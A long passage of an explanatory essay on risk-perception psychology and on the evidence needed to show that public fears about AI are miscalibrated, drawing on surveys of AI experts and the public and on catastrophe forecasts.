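Many of these qualities go together. For example, people tend to see the hazards they dread as fatal and hard to control. Fischhoff and his colleagues used factor analysis, which summarizes many correlated scores with a few underlying dimensions, and found that two were enough. *Dread risk* combines catastrophic potential, near-certain death and a gut feeling of dread. *Unknown risk*, or unfamiliarity, combines newness, delayed effects and poor understanding by science or by the people exposed. In 1978, involuntary exposure was part of unknown risk, but by 2013 it contributed more to dread risk.

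People ranked the hazards in much the same order in 2013 as in 1978, with a correlation of 0.83 between the two rankings, where 1 would mean an identical order. In 1978, people wanted larger cuts in the risks they rated higher. In the 2013 study, a high risk score did not mean that people wanted the risk reduced. Handguns scored highest, at 77, yet participants on average thought their present risk was about acceptable. Motor vehicles scored 50, and the people who had judged risks wanted them nearly eight times safer.

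*Rating the Risks* (1979), by Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, added students, members of the Active Club (a business and professional club), and 15 professional risk experts. In the table, 1 is the riskiest of the 30 hazards. The last row gives the correlation between each group's risk ratings and the best technical estimates of yearly deaths, which existed for 25 of the hazards.

| | League of Women Voters | Students | Active Club | Experts |
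|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | 1 | 1 | 8 | 20 |
| Motor vehicles | 2 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Swimming | 19 | 30 | 17 | 10 |
| X-rays | 22 | 17 | 24 | 7 |
| Correlation with yearly deaths | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.92 |

Experts, unlike lay people, seemed to use "risk" to mean deaths per year. Four things predicted the ratings of League members and students almost perfectly: how much they dreaded a hazard, how likely they thought a mishap was to kill, and how many deaths they expected in a normal year and in a disastrous one. None of the nine qualities predicted the experts' ratings.

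League members gave nuclear power the highest risk score of any hazard, even though they expected it to cause the fewest deaths in an ordinary year. For a disastrous year, however, almost 40% of respondents expected it to cause more than 10,000 deaths, and over 25% expected at least 100,000. The government's Reactor Safety Study had concluded that the worst credible accident would kill 3,300 people promptly, with odds of about 2,000,000 to 1 against it in any given year. The 3,300 figure excludes later deaths from cancer, so it is not strictly comparable with the respondents' estimates, but lay people and officials plainly disagreed about a matter of fact.

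That disagreement still doesn't explain why the League ranked nuclear power as riskier than cars, which then killed about 50,000 Americans a year. Opponents of nuclear power expected a serious accident within their lifetimes that would kill hundreds of thousands or even millions of people. But even an accident that kills a million people once in 50 years kills an average of 20,000 a year, less than half as many as cars did. People who expect such an accident and rank nuclear power above cars must either be giving extra weight to catastrophe or giving little weight to how rarely it would happen, and we can't tell which from the ratings alone.

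### Errors that could distort a rating

Slovic and his colleagues first looked for mistakes in the public's judgments. One possible source was the *availability heuristic*, a mental shortcut by which people judge an event to be frequent if examples come easily to mind. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes an experiment in which students and League members learned that motor vehicle accidents killed 50,000 Americans a year and then estimated the yearly deaths from 40 other causes. They mostly knew which causes were common and which were rare. But they thought accidents killed as many people as diseases, which killed about 15 times as many, and that homicide was about as common as death by stroke, which was about 11 times as common.

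Participants generally overestimated rare causes of death and underestimated common ones. Some of this is expected, since people who are unsure of a number tend to guess a middling one, which is too high for rare causes and too low for common ones. But this tendency would not reverse the order of two causes, and participants put homicide ahead of diabetes and stomach cancer, both of which killed more people.

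Newspaper coverage was skewed in similar ways. Two American papers on opposite coasts ran about three times as many articles about homicide as about deaths from disease, though disease killed almost 100 times as many people. The correlation between people's estimates and the deaths reported in the papers was about 0.70, and between 0.85 and 0.89 after adjusting for how common each cause really was. This could be because people learn about danger from the news or, as Slovic and colleagues acknowledge, because editors print what already worries their readers.

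Availability can leave people too calm as well as too frightened. *Lesson 2 Background Notes*, a set of teaching materials on the 1970s research, gives a technical estimate of 150,000 deaths a year from smoking, while League members guessed 6,900 and students 2,400. Experts can also overlook possibilities they aren't shown. In another experiment, students saw a diagram of the reasons a car might fail to start and estimated how often each was the cause. Students whose diagram left out three of the main branches should have raised their figure for "all other problems" from about 8% to 47%, but they only doubled it. Professional mechanics with about 15 years' experience did almost as badly.

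A second proposed error is the *affect heuristic*, by which people judge the risks and benefits of a technology from their overall feeling about it. *The affect heuristic in judgments of risks and benefits* (Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues, 2000) reports a test in which participants read about only the risks or only the benefits of a technology. Those who read that nuclear power had large benefits tended to rate its risks lower, and those who read that its risks were low tended to rate its benefits higher. This looks like a mistake, because usefulness is no evidence of safety. A defender could reply that participants had little else to go on, and that societies tend to take some care in managing the technologies they depend on.

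Fox-Glassman and Weber found no relationship between average risk and average benefit ratings across their 30 hazards. But different people rated the risks and the benefits, so no one person's feelings could affect both scores. The affect heuristic applies when the same person judges both, as people normally do when they form an opinion about a technology.

*Probability neglect*, a term from Cass Sunstein, is the tendency to react to how bad an outcome would be while barely considering how likely it is. In *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001) asked separate groups what they would pay to avoid a 1% or a 99% chance of something unpleasant. When the risk was losing $20, the median answers were $1 and $18, close to the expected losses of $0.20 and $19.80. When it was a short, painful electric shock, the median answers were $7 and $10, an increase of less than half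 for a shock that was 99 times as likely.

If fear of AI works like fear of the shock, a person who gives extinction a 1% chance may report as much worry as one who gives it a 50% chance. Equal worry would not prove that people neglect probability, though, since even a 1% chance of extinction is good reason for great concern. To test for this neglect, a researcher would have to change people's estimates and see whether their concern, or how much they would pay for safety, changes too.

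### What deaths per year leave out

Measuring a risk by deaths per year is a decision about what matters. Suppose a type of machine kills one volunteer operator a year in each of 100 towns, while an old dam has a 1% chance each year of killing 10,000 people in the valley below it. Each kills an average of 100 people a year. A voter can fear the dam more without miscalculating, because it could destroy a whole community at once, and the people below it may never have agreed to the danger or received any of the electricity.

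Slovic and colleagues argued that tables comparing hazards by deaths omit things people reasonably care about, including consent, control, the threat to future generations and whether those who bear a risk also benefit. They did not consider public fear of nuclear power irrational. People knew that the facts were in dispute and that experts had been wrong before, for example when doctors treated enlarged tonsils with radiation. The committee that reviewed the Reactor Safety Study for the government was "certain that the error bands are understated," meaning that the study had claimed more precision than it had.

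A much larger survey supports the same conclusion. Friedman (2014) asked 3,000 people to compare 100 life-threatening risks. The correlation between perceived and actual deaths was 0.82, much higher than for lay groups' risk ratings in the 1970s, perhaps because Friedman measured views about mortality separately from other views about each risk. These perceptions explained little about which policies people preferred. Respondents' judgments about the victims' status and the proper role of government explained more, whatever their party or education.

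Slovic (2012), in *The perception gap*, noted that most radiation experts still rated nuclear power and nuclear waste as less risky than the public did, but rated medical X-rays and radon, a natural radioactive gas, as more risky. He attributed the difference to factors such as trust. It is sensible to consider trust when judging a reactor, because its safety depends on the people who run it. But nobody manages natural radon, and a householder who ignores it because there is nobody to distrust is letting a sound concern about institutions distort her judgment of a physical danger.

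Some of the qualities that lay people weigh also depend on facts, which people can get wrong. Whether a reactor accident could kill 100,000 people is a question for physicists and doctors. A woman who prefers driving to flying because she controls the car is partly expressing a preference, but she may also overestimate her control. Slovic and colleagues reported that the great majority of people believe they drive better than average. Even a bad driver makes many trips without an accident, which seems to confirm her skill.

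### How solid is the expert-lay gap?

Most accounts of the gap go back to a panel of 15 experts. *Differences in expert and lay judgements of risk* (Rowe and Wright, 2001) reviewed all nine empirical studies comparing expert and lay judgments and found little evidence that experts judged risk differently from the public or more accurately.

Wright, Bolger and Rowe, in *Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk*, explain why the famous correlations are weak evidence. Of the nine studies, only the original had checked whether experts' or lay people's ratings were closer to real frequencies, so the belief that experts are more accurate rested on that study's 15 experts. None of them could have known much about every item on a list that included mountain climbing, nuclear power and spray cans. The experts may also have taken "risk" to mean death rates, while the lay groups took it to mean an overall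 judgment. If so, the difference in their ratings doesn't show that the lay groups were wrong. However, the instructions did mention the "risk of dying," so lay people who let dread affect their scores were at least departing from the instructions.

The panel was also unusual in being more worried than the public. It scored 26 of the 30 hazards higher than any lay group did, whereas experts in most later studies, such as toxicologists and nuclear scientists, saw less risk than lay people did. In one exception, students' ratings of countries' political riskiness closely matched those of professional analysts.

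Wright and his colleagues tried a fairer test with life insurance underwriters, whose job is to judge how likely applicants are to die. Both the underwriters and a group of students ranked potentially deadly events in roughly the right order but overestimated how likely they were. The underwriters were better at estimating how many times more often one event killed than another, but even then they made the same general errors as the students. Underwriters get little feedback on their judgments, since an applicant they should have refused may not die for 20 years.

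Some of the remaining gap may come from who the experts are. *Gender, Race, and Perception of Risks*, a national survey of 1,275 white and 217 nonwhite Americans, found that white men saw environmental health risks as much smaller and more acceptable than everyone else did. White women saw much higher risks than white men, but nonwhite men and women gave answers similar to each other's. A panel of mostly white men would therefore probably rate these risks lower than the public does, even if its members had no special knowledge.

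Sjöberg (2006), in *Myths of the Psychometric Paradigm and how they can misinform risk communication*, rejects much of the standard account. He argues that novelty has little effect on perceived risk, that researchers have measured dread badly, and that the model leaves most of the variation in perceived risk unexplained. The last point can be consistent with the claim that dread and expected deaths predict lay ratings almost perfectly, because that claim was about group averages, in which individual differences cancel out. Dread might explain why people on average rate nuclear power as riskier than X-rays without explaining much about why one person fears a reactor and a neighbour does not.

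He also finds that experts perceive risk much as the public does, except when they are responsible for managing it. They then judge it to be far smaller than the public does. They may know their own safeguards better than outsiders do, or they may have persuaded themselves that they are doing a good job. Either way, it matters whether an expert on AI risk studies the technology or works for a company that sells it.

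### When knowledge widens disagreement

If ignorance explained the gap, people would move towards the expert view as they learned more. Dan Kahan, a professor of law and psychology at Yale, has tested this in studies of what he calls *cultural cognition*, the tendency to form beliefs about danger that fit the values of one's own group. This idea builds on the cultural theory of risk, which holds that people fear things that threaten the social order they favour.

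Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2012), in *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy on perceived climate change risks*, measured the scientific knowledge and number skills of about 1,500 American adults and asked how much risk they saw in climate change. Overall, people who scored higher were slightly less worried. Higher scores went with less concern among people who favoured hierarchy and individual freedom, but with slightly more concern among those who favoured equality and community. The highest scorers in the two groups were therefore further apart than the lowest scorers.

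The study compared people at one point in time, so it could not show that learning had caused the split. A later experiment, reported in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government* (2017), came closer to showing a cause. Kahan, Peters and colleagues gave about 1,100 people the results of an invented trial of a skin cream for rashes.

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
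| Did not use it | 107 | 21 |

The right comparison is between proportions, although the 223 people who improved with the cream are easier to notice. About 75% of people who used the cream improved, compared with 84% of people who didn't use it, so the cream seemed to do harm. People who were good with numbers were more likely to see this. Other participants saw the same figures presented as the results of a ban on carrying concealed handguns, with crime falling or rising instead of a rash getting better or worse. Here skill with numbers helped people mainly when the right answer suited their politics, so the most numerate liberals and conservatives disagreed more than the least numerate ones did. Presumably the most numerate people checked their first impression mainly when it went against their politics.

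These findings undermine the assumption that a frightened public simply needs the facts, but they don't show that the fear is correct. When two groups disagree about whether a gun law reduces crime, at least one of them is wrong, however skilfully each defends its view. Experts also have values and belong to groups, and nothing in the experiments suggests that technical skill would protect them from bias.

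Evidence that AI attitudes follow such worldviews is weaker. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (Rafe, Baitullah and Das, 2026) sorted 5,255 American adults from a Pew survey into four groups, the largest being "Concerned Pragmatists" (43%) and "Extreme Alarm" (29%). People who worried more about AI also rated speeding, drunk driving and other road dangers in their community as more serious. The paper takes this as support for the cultural theory of risk, but it could equally mean that some people worry more about everything, or that some tend to choose the strongest answer a survey offers.

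### AI researchers and the public

The most detailed American comparison is Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, based on surveys of 5,410 adults and 1,013 experts in 2024. The experts lived in the United States and had written papers for AI conferences or presented at them. Among the experts, 47% were more excited than concerned about the growing use of AI in daily life, and 15% were more concerned than excited. Among the public, 11% were more excited and 51% were more concerned.

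| | Public | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Highly concerned about AI eliminating jobs | 56% | 25% |
| Highly concerned about loss of human connection | 57% | 37% |
| Highly concerned about people getting inaccurate information | 66% | 70% |
| Highly concerned about bias in AI | 55% | 55% |
| Think AI would do better than people whose job is driving | 19% | 51% |
| Think AI is more likely to benefit than harm them personally | 24% | 76% |

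Men were much more enthusiastic about AI than women, and the published percentages imply that only about a quarter to a third of the experts were women. If half had been women, and the views of men and women had stayed the same, about 42% of the experts would have been more excited than concerned and about 18% more concerned than excited. The gap with the public would still be very large, so gender explains little of it.

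Experts and the public were roughly equally worried about inaccurate information and bias. The criticism that public concern about AI is irrational because experts don't share it can therefore apply only to particular concerns, and jobs are the clearest example.

Part of the disagreement over jobs is factual. In the same surveys, 64% of the public and 39% of the experts expected AI to lead to fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years. Outcomes can eventually test this forecast, although it doesn't specify how many fewer. The gap between the public and the experts was slightly larger for concern (31 percentage points) than for the forecast (25 points). People who agree on the forecast can still differ in concern, because one person may fear for their own job and another may expect new work to make up for the loss.

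Driving ability is easier to judge, since accident records can show whether software drives better than people. The public rated AI's driving lower than experts did. Lay respondents' greater worry did not come from rating AI as more capable than experts did, at least on the tasks in the survey. If anything, their low opinion of AI's driving would give them more reason to fear riding in a driverless car.

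The correct answer to the question about personal benefit depends on who is answering. A researcher whose salary and reputation depend on AI may be right that it will probably help her, and an illustrator who has lost clients to an image generator may be right that it will probably harm him. The 76% and 24% figures could therefore both be accurate without showing whether AI is good for the country.

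*Misalignments in AI Perception* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 1,110 members of the public and 119 academic AI experts, who rated their own expertise, about 71 possible developments in AI, from AI creating many jobs to AI regarding humans as a threat. Each person scored 15 of them on how likely they were within ten years, how risky, how useful, and how good or bad overall. The experts rated the developments as more likely, less risky, more useful and better overall than the public did.

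The risk score in that analysis came from a question about danger to the respondent personally. Brauner and colleagues also asked about harm to society but dropped that question because the answers closely followed those about personal risk. People may be judging society's prospects by their own, or their own by society's. Either would make it hard to tell whether experts' ratings reflect their better knowledge or their better position. The study had only 119 experts, and each development received about 25 expert ratings on average, so the overall pattern is more reliable than the gap between experts and the public on any one development.

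Brauner and colleagues also estimated how much perceived risk and perceived benefit each counted towards the overall judgment. For the public, risk counted about half as much as benefit, and for experts about a third as much. In a simplified form,

overall value = benefit − *w* × risk,

where *w* is about 1/2 for the public and 1/3 for experts. Suppose both groups give a development a benefit of 4 and a risk of 10. The public's overall value is 4 − 5 = −1, and the experts' is 4 − 3.3 = +0.7. The two groups agree completely about the risk and the benefit, and still one opposes the development and the other welcomes it.

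This difference in weights is the closest thing in either survey to a pure difference in values, and data on outcomes could not show that one group's weighting is right. It is smaller than the usual picture of a fearful public suggests, since both groups gave more weight to benefit than to risk. However, the weights are statistical summaries of how the scores moved together, and they may partly reflect how each group used the scales. For example, an academic who calls a development risky may mean something milder than a member of the public who uses the same word.

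Both surveys date from 2024, and AI has changed so much since then that both groups' opinions may have shifted. One of Pew's findings may last longer because it concerns how experts' views differ by workplace. Pew found that 55% of experts and 59% of the public had little or no confidence that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly. The share was 60% among experts at universities and 39% among those at private companies, a difference in the direction Sjöberg's work on risk managers would predict. Company researchers may be more confident because they have seen the safeguards from the inside or because they find it hard to doubt their own employer. Some may have taken the job because they already trusted the industry.

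## What would show that a public fear about AI is miscalibrated?

A critic who blames the public for disagreeing with experts needs evidence beyond the disagreement itself, and five kinds could help. The harms people feared may happen less often than they expected. Their estimate of the risk may differ from that of experts who have proved reliable. Their beliefs may contradict one another. Their fear may stay the same whatever they learn. Or the fear may have a cause that would have produced it even if there were no danger. Each can count against a fear, but the critic has to rule out explanations that are consistent with the fear being calibrated.

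### Comparing fears with outcomes

Ben, the neighbour who expected 27 harms in a year that brought 14, failed the most direct test, which compares the expected number of harms with the actual number. Dawid's *On Individual Risk* (2014) argues that anyone who sincerely states a probability for each of many events must also be convinced that, in the long run, the events will happen about as often as those probabilities imply. A long-run mismatch therefore discredits the whole set of forecasts. Dawid calls the comparison a minimal "sanity check" because even a poor forecaster can pass it.

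A low count of AI harms may only mean that many went unnoticed. Medical researchers face the same problem when a trial finds no side effects, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises them to ask how thoroughly the investigators looked for side effects, how many patients they followed, and for how long. The same questions apply to AI. A bank may never learn that a caller used a cloned voice, and a hospital may not trace a missed tumour to its software.

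### When fear prevents the harm

The best defence of a fear that did not come true is that people acted on it. Suppose an engineer finds that a dam has a 40% chance of failing within ten years. The town repairs it, which cuts the chance to 2%, and the dam holds. Some residents then complain that they paid for nothing. But the 40% was the chance for an unrepaired dam, and the survival of a repaired one doesn't show that the figure was too high. This is the *prevention paradox*: a feared harm may fail to occur because the fear led people to take precautions. (Epidemiologists first used the name for a different puzzle, about why most cases of a disease can arise among people at low risk.)

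In *The Prophet's Paradox* (Marginal Revolution, 2025), the economist Alex Tabarrok argues that the more people believe a warning at the time, the less credit they give it afterwards, so politicians gain more from handling emergencies than from avoiding them. A critic of his work had cited 1980s warnings about ozone depletion and skin cancer as an example of exaggeration. Tabarrok replied that the disaster did not happen partly because of the Montreal Protocol, a treaty under which governments cut the use of ozone-destroying chemicals.

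When precautions reduce a feared harm, whether the fear was miscalibrated depends on what the person was estimating. She may have meant how likely the harm was if nobody did anything, or how likely it was given what people would probably do. Only the second estimate can be checked against outcomes. If she gives each of 50 harms a 40% chance and precautions then cut that chance to 20%, about 10 will happen rather than 20. Her estimates may have been exactly right for a world without precautions, but if she was forecasting what would happen, they were too high because she didn't account for how other people would react. Pollsters seldom tell respondents which estimate they want.

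Anyone defending a fear that didn't come true can say that precautions prevented the harm, so they should produce some evidence that the precautions worked. Many people feared that computers would fail when the date changed from 1999 to 2000, and very few did. *Why The Century Date Change Occurred So Smoothly* (2017) reports on a conference whose participants were surprised by how little disruption there had been. Staff had dealt with most problems quickly and avoided others by switching to manual operation. But fewer of the small computers built into machinery were vulnerable than people had first feared. There was less disruption than expected partly because of precautions and partly because the fear was exaggerated.

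A researcher can sometimes tell a calibrated fear from an exaggerated one by comparing places that took strong precautions with places that took weak ones. If banks that call customers back before large transfers lose much less to voice-cloning fraud than banks that don't, the danger was real and the precaution worked. If both groups lose almost nothing, the fear was probably too strong.

This comparison is impossible when the whole world shares one outcome. Nobody can observe, for example, what would have happened without the 1987 Montreal Protocol. *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026), which scores forecasts of simulated worlds, cites earlier work arguing that forecasts of what a policy would change matter most to decision makers, but that nobody can check them in the real world. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, describes how the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies prediction,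 avoids this problem by using Freeciv, a strategy game about building civilisations. The researchers can load a saved game, change exactly one thing and observe the difference it makes.

A prediction can also help bring about what it describes. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, point out that optimistic forecasts about AI attract money, talent and regulators' attention. They compare this with Moore's Law, which began as an observation about progress in computer chips and became the industry's schedule. A widespread belief that AI will soon be dangerously powerful could therefore slow its development or speed it up, so the outcome may reveal little about whether the belief was reasonable when people formed it.

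### Catastrophes with no record

Outcomes are least helpful for judging the worst fears about AI. A drug may cause a side effect even if none of the *n* patients in a trial suffers it. Under the *rule of three*, which *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes as a regulatory requirement, researchers put the upper limit on the risk at 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. If each patient's risk is *p*, the chance that all *n* are unharmed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which for small *p* falls to 5% when *p* is close to 3/*n*. A trial of 300 patients without a case is therefore good evidence against a risk above 1%, but not against a risk of one in 500.

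By the same rule, thirty years without a catastrophe are compatible with a risk as high as 10% a year. For AI, the figure to test might come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), in which the Forecasting Research Institute repeatedly surveys the same experts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts. LEAP also surveys members of the American public and *superforecasters*, people with a measured record of unusually accurate predictions. In the ninth wave, in May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 2% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of humanity by 2050. That is about 0.08% a year, and ruling out a risk of that size would take more than 3,600 years without such a catastrophe. The years would also have to be alike, and a year without a catastrophe while AI is weak is poor evidence about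 stronger AI.

A forecaster's success on ordinary questions doesn't show that their estimates of rare dangers are reliable. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2024) explains that the usual checks measure overall performance, so forecasts can pass them and still be unreliable for extreme events. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one of them never states a chance below 1%. That forecaster would overstate a one-in-a-million danger ten-thousandfold. Yet Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that, under a common scoring rule, each would have to make on the order of a hundred million forecasts before the better one was 95% likely to score higher.

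The two forecasters answer different questions. If both answered the same ones, a similar calculation suggests that detecting the flaw would take around 100,000 questions, or around 1,000 if every question concerned a risk below 1%. The flaw is therefore detectable in principle, but detecting it would still take a thousand rare, unrelated dangers with known outcomes, and no such list exists for AI catastrophes.

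Judging people only after a disaster creates the opposite distortion. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) observes that the public often evaluates forecasts only after an extreme event, which rewards forecasters who always predict calamity. Someone who predicts disaster every year will look wise in the one year it happens, and people will forget the years when the calm forecasters were right.

People can also make the mistake of expecting no catastrophe because none has happened yet. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "Lucretius problem" for inferring future risks only from past experience. The paper divides catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined and those that nobody has imagined. A count of past outcomes covers only the first group. The paper proposes that one team write detailed scenarios and a separate team of insurance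 underwriters estimate how likely and costly each would be.

American insurers already do part of this for terrorism. In one exercise, the government asked them to estimate their losses from a radioactive car bomb at a particular street corner in Atlanta. Carpenter and colleagues expect their method to reduce complacency as well as overreaction. The method would at least give critics of public fear a benchmark where outcomes don't provide one, although the underwriters would have no record of accuracy on such events either.

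### Comparing fears with expert estimates

When there are no outcomes to check a fear against, critics usually compare it with expert opinion. If the experts have been accurate on similar questions, a large gap between their estimates and the public's shows that the public is probably wrong by about that much, but such a record is hard to establish for AI. Sarma and colleagues warn that people who are well calibrated on short, precise questions may be badly calibrated on long, vague ones. They also see no empirical basis for deciding how much weight to give AI researchers, who know the technology, relative to superforecasters, who know forecasting.

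Estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe also depend on whom the critic asks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduced a dashboard that reports the median forecast of four leading AI models. In September 2026 the median was a 6% chance of a catastrophe on LEAP's scale by 2050, three times the human experts' figure, and individual forecasts ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. The institute also quoted Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who has estimated a 25% chance of human extinction within a few decades. A member of the public who gave a 5% chance of a catastrophe by 2050 would be alarmist compared with the experts, close to the models' median and relaxed compared with Amodei.

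Experts may also use the same word for different events. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of 272 experts, respondents gave 18 of 24 AI risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. The highest figure was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities, according to Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026). LEAP's experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.3%. The MIT survey counted as catastrophic any event with more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible damage on the scale of a civilisation, while LEAP counted only events that kill hundreds of millions of people. MIT also reported averages, which a few very high answers can raise, while LEAP reported medians.

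When the public and reliable experts disagree about a risk, the strongest explanation other than bias is that they answered different questions. Members of the League of Women Voters, for example, may have considered more than yearly deaths when they rated the risk of nuclear power. People may also know something that experts don't, as an illustrator knows which clients have stopped calling.

### Contradictory beliefs

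Someone who gives a 10% chance to a catastrophe caused by AI this century but a 5% chance to a catastrophe from any cause is being inconsistent, because the second includes the first. LEAP's experts gave consistent median estimates for 2100. Assuming rapid AI progress, they were 10% for an AI catastrophe and 15% for one from any cause.

The contradiction doesn't show which of the man's beliefs is wrong. He could fix it by lowering his figure for AI to 5% or by raising his figure for all causes to 10%. A critic who finds such an error has shown that the man's numbers are unreliable, but not that he is too afraid of AI.

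People can also fail to respond to the scale of a harm. If a group gave a 35% chance to an AI event that kills at least 50 people and the same chance to one that kills a tenth of humanity, it would be making a plain error, because those answers imply that practically every deadly AI event becomes a global catastrophe. Equal worry about the two events is weaker evidence of miscalibration, because a respondent who chooses "very concerned" for the smaller one can't choose a stronger answer for the larger.

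Many contradictions in survey results can be explained by how the answers are combined, even if each person's answers are consistent. Suppose three people estimate the chances of two dangers that cannot both happen. The first says 10% and 0%, the second says 0% and 10%, and the third says 10% for each. The median for each danger is 10%, so the two medians add up to 20%. But the three people's estimates of the chance that either danger happens are 10%, 10% and 20%, with a median of 10%.

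The format of a survey question can matter even more. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) reports that one change of format in a 2023 survey moved the median estimate of the probability of human extinction by a factor of 750,000. Someone who means "very unlikely" may write 5% because small percentages are unfamiliar. A critic who calls the fear miscalibrated then has to show that the respondent believes the figure.

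### Fears that evidence does not change

A calibrated fear should weaken when people learn reassuring facts and strengthen when they learn worrying ones. If a fear stays the same either way, it doesn't depend on the facts, so it could be accurate only by luck. The same is true of public calm that stays the same whatever people learn.

Knowing how far a belief ought to move is difficult. Hahn and Harris (2014) stress in *What Does It Mean to be Biased* that measuring bias requires a model of the best possible response. For beliefs, that model is Bayes' rule. A person multiplies her odds that a danger is real by the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the danger is real than if it isn't. A woman who gives a danger a 20% chance has odds of 1 to 4. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2 should move her to 1 to 2, or 33%. Evidence with a ratio of 1.1 should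 move her only to about 22%, a change that few surveys could detect.

Sometimes new evidence should not change a person's estimate at all. Suppose an AI company publishes a study finding that its product is safe. If the woman thinks the company would have published a favourable study whether or not the product was safe, the likelihood ratio is 1, and she should keep her estimate. Justified distrust can therefore look like stubbornness. *The skeptical import of motivated reasoning* (2023) argues that people who examine unwelcome evidence more closely, or whose views move further apart after reading the same material, need not be irrational. A claim that conflicts with much of what a person already knows deserves closer scrutiny than one that fits.

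Experts can be just as hard to persuade. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, 22 forecasters and specialists who disagreed about the danger of AI discussed their differences and barely changed one another's minds. They may have been stubborn, or nobody may have had strong evidence to offer. Either could also explain why members of the public keep their fears after a briefing.

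### Fears with the wrong cause

Some critics attribute fear of AI to films, sensational news or a general gloom about the future. Yim (2023), in *The Puzzle of Motivated Reasoning*, calls an influence on belief irrelevant when it has no bearing on whether the belief is true. For AI, the test is whether the influence would have produced the fear even if AI were safe. If a film frightens 60% of its audience whether or not the danger it shows is real, a poll of that audience provides no evidence about the danger.

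A fear that fails this test can still be correct. The poll has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it should not change anyone's estimate of the danger. To show that the fear is too strong, the critic needs separate evidence about how large the danger is.

*Red teaming existential risk from AI* asks how so many intelligent people who warn about AI could agree on an unreasonable position. It suggests a combination of general foreboding and motivated reasoning, which means reasoning towards a conclusion one already wants. It also cites the psychologist Tali Sharot, who has found that people tend to be optimistic about their own lives and pessimistic about society. These tendencies may well be part of the explanation, but the question assumes that the position is unreasonable, which the essay still has to show.

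Narayanan and Kapoor also question the origins of experts' beliefs about AI. People who believe that AI can change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and they then work among colleagues who share that belief. In the AI safety community, they argue, giving a high probability of doom can be a way to signal commitment. Scoring rules for forecasts may also push estimates up. One popular rule imposes an infinite penalty for giving a 0% chance to something that happens, but almost no penalty for overstating a tiny risk, so an uncertain forecaster has reason to choose a figure at the high end of her range. A critic who rejects public fear because of its origins should also examine the origins of the expert estimates used as the benchmark.

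The best defence of a fear against this test is that its suspected cause may depend on the facts. Most people learn about AI fraud from the news. Suppose journalists write more about it when it is more common. Then the news would have frightened people less if fraud were rarer, so their fear is some evidence of how common it is.

### A worked example: 35% against 62%

One question from LEAP's ninth wave shows how hard it is to settle whether a public fear about AI is miscalibrated. It asked for the chance that, before the end of 2050, an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports median answers of 35% among the public, 62% among experts and 70% among superforecasters. The public gave the lowest estimate, even though it tells pollsters that it is very worried about AI. If experts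 are the benchmark, the public underestimates this risk.

If events of this kind arrive at a constant rate *r* per year, the chance of at least one in *T* years is 1 − e^(−*rT*). The survey took place about 24.5 years before the end of 2050, so a stated chance *P* implies *r* = −ln(1 − *P*)/24.5. For the public, *r* is 0.431/24.5, or about 1.8% a year.

| | Public | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
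| Stated chance of an event by the end of 2050 | 35% | 62% | 70% |
| Implied yearly rate | 1.8% | 3.9% | 4.9% |
| Chance of no event in five years | 92% | 82% | 78% |
| Chance of at least one event in five years | 8% | 18% | 22% |

Five years of observation would fall well short of settling whether the public's or the experts' estimate is right. If no event occurs in that time, the odds shift toward the public's estimate by a factor of 0.92/0.82, or about 1.1. An observer who had thought the two equally likely to be right would now give the public's estimate about a 53% chance. If an event occurs, the odds shift toward the experts' estimate by a factor of about 2.1, and the observer would give it about a 68% chance.

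Waiting until 2050 would do little to settle which figure is better. If no event has happened by then, the evidence will favour the public's figure over the experts' by 65/38, or about 1.7, and if one has, it will favour the experts' by 62/35, or about 1.8. These ratios follow from the stated chances alone, without assuming a constant rate. At constant rates, it would take about a century without an event to favour the public's figure by ten to one.

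The constant rate is a simplification, since people are using AI for more and more tasks and safeguards are changing, but it fits the experts' answers well. They thought that if an event happened by 2050, there was a 25% chance it would come by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2035. Multiplied by 62%, those figures give chances of about 16% by 2031 and 31% by 2035, and a constant rate of 3.9% reaches them in late 2030 and late 2035. The public may have assumed a different timetable. If lay respondents put half of their 35% chance in the first five years, their chance for that period would be about the same as the experts', and five years without an event would not favour either group.

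People could also disagree about what counts. The forecasters most often expected such an event to come from cyberattacks or errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. After a long blackout with several causes, officials might argue for years about whether AI caused it and what it cost.

Asking more questions can settle such disputes faster. If the two groups disagreed by the same amount on about fifteen unrelated harms, the outcomes would typically favour the more accurate group by around ten to one. The questions would also need early deadlines, as some in LEAP's ninth wave had. One was about the cybercrime losses that Americans report to the FBI, which were nearly $21 billion in 2025. The median expert expected $25 billion in 2026 if AI progress is slow and $31 billion if it is rapid.

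### What a complete charge must state

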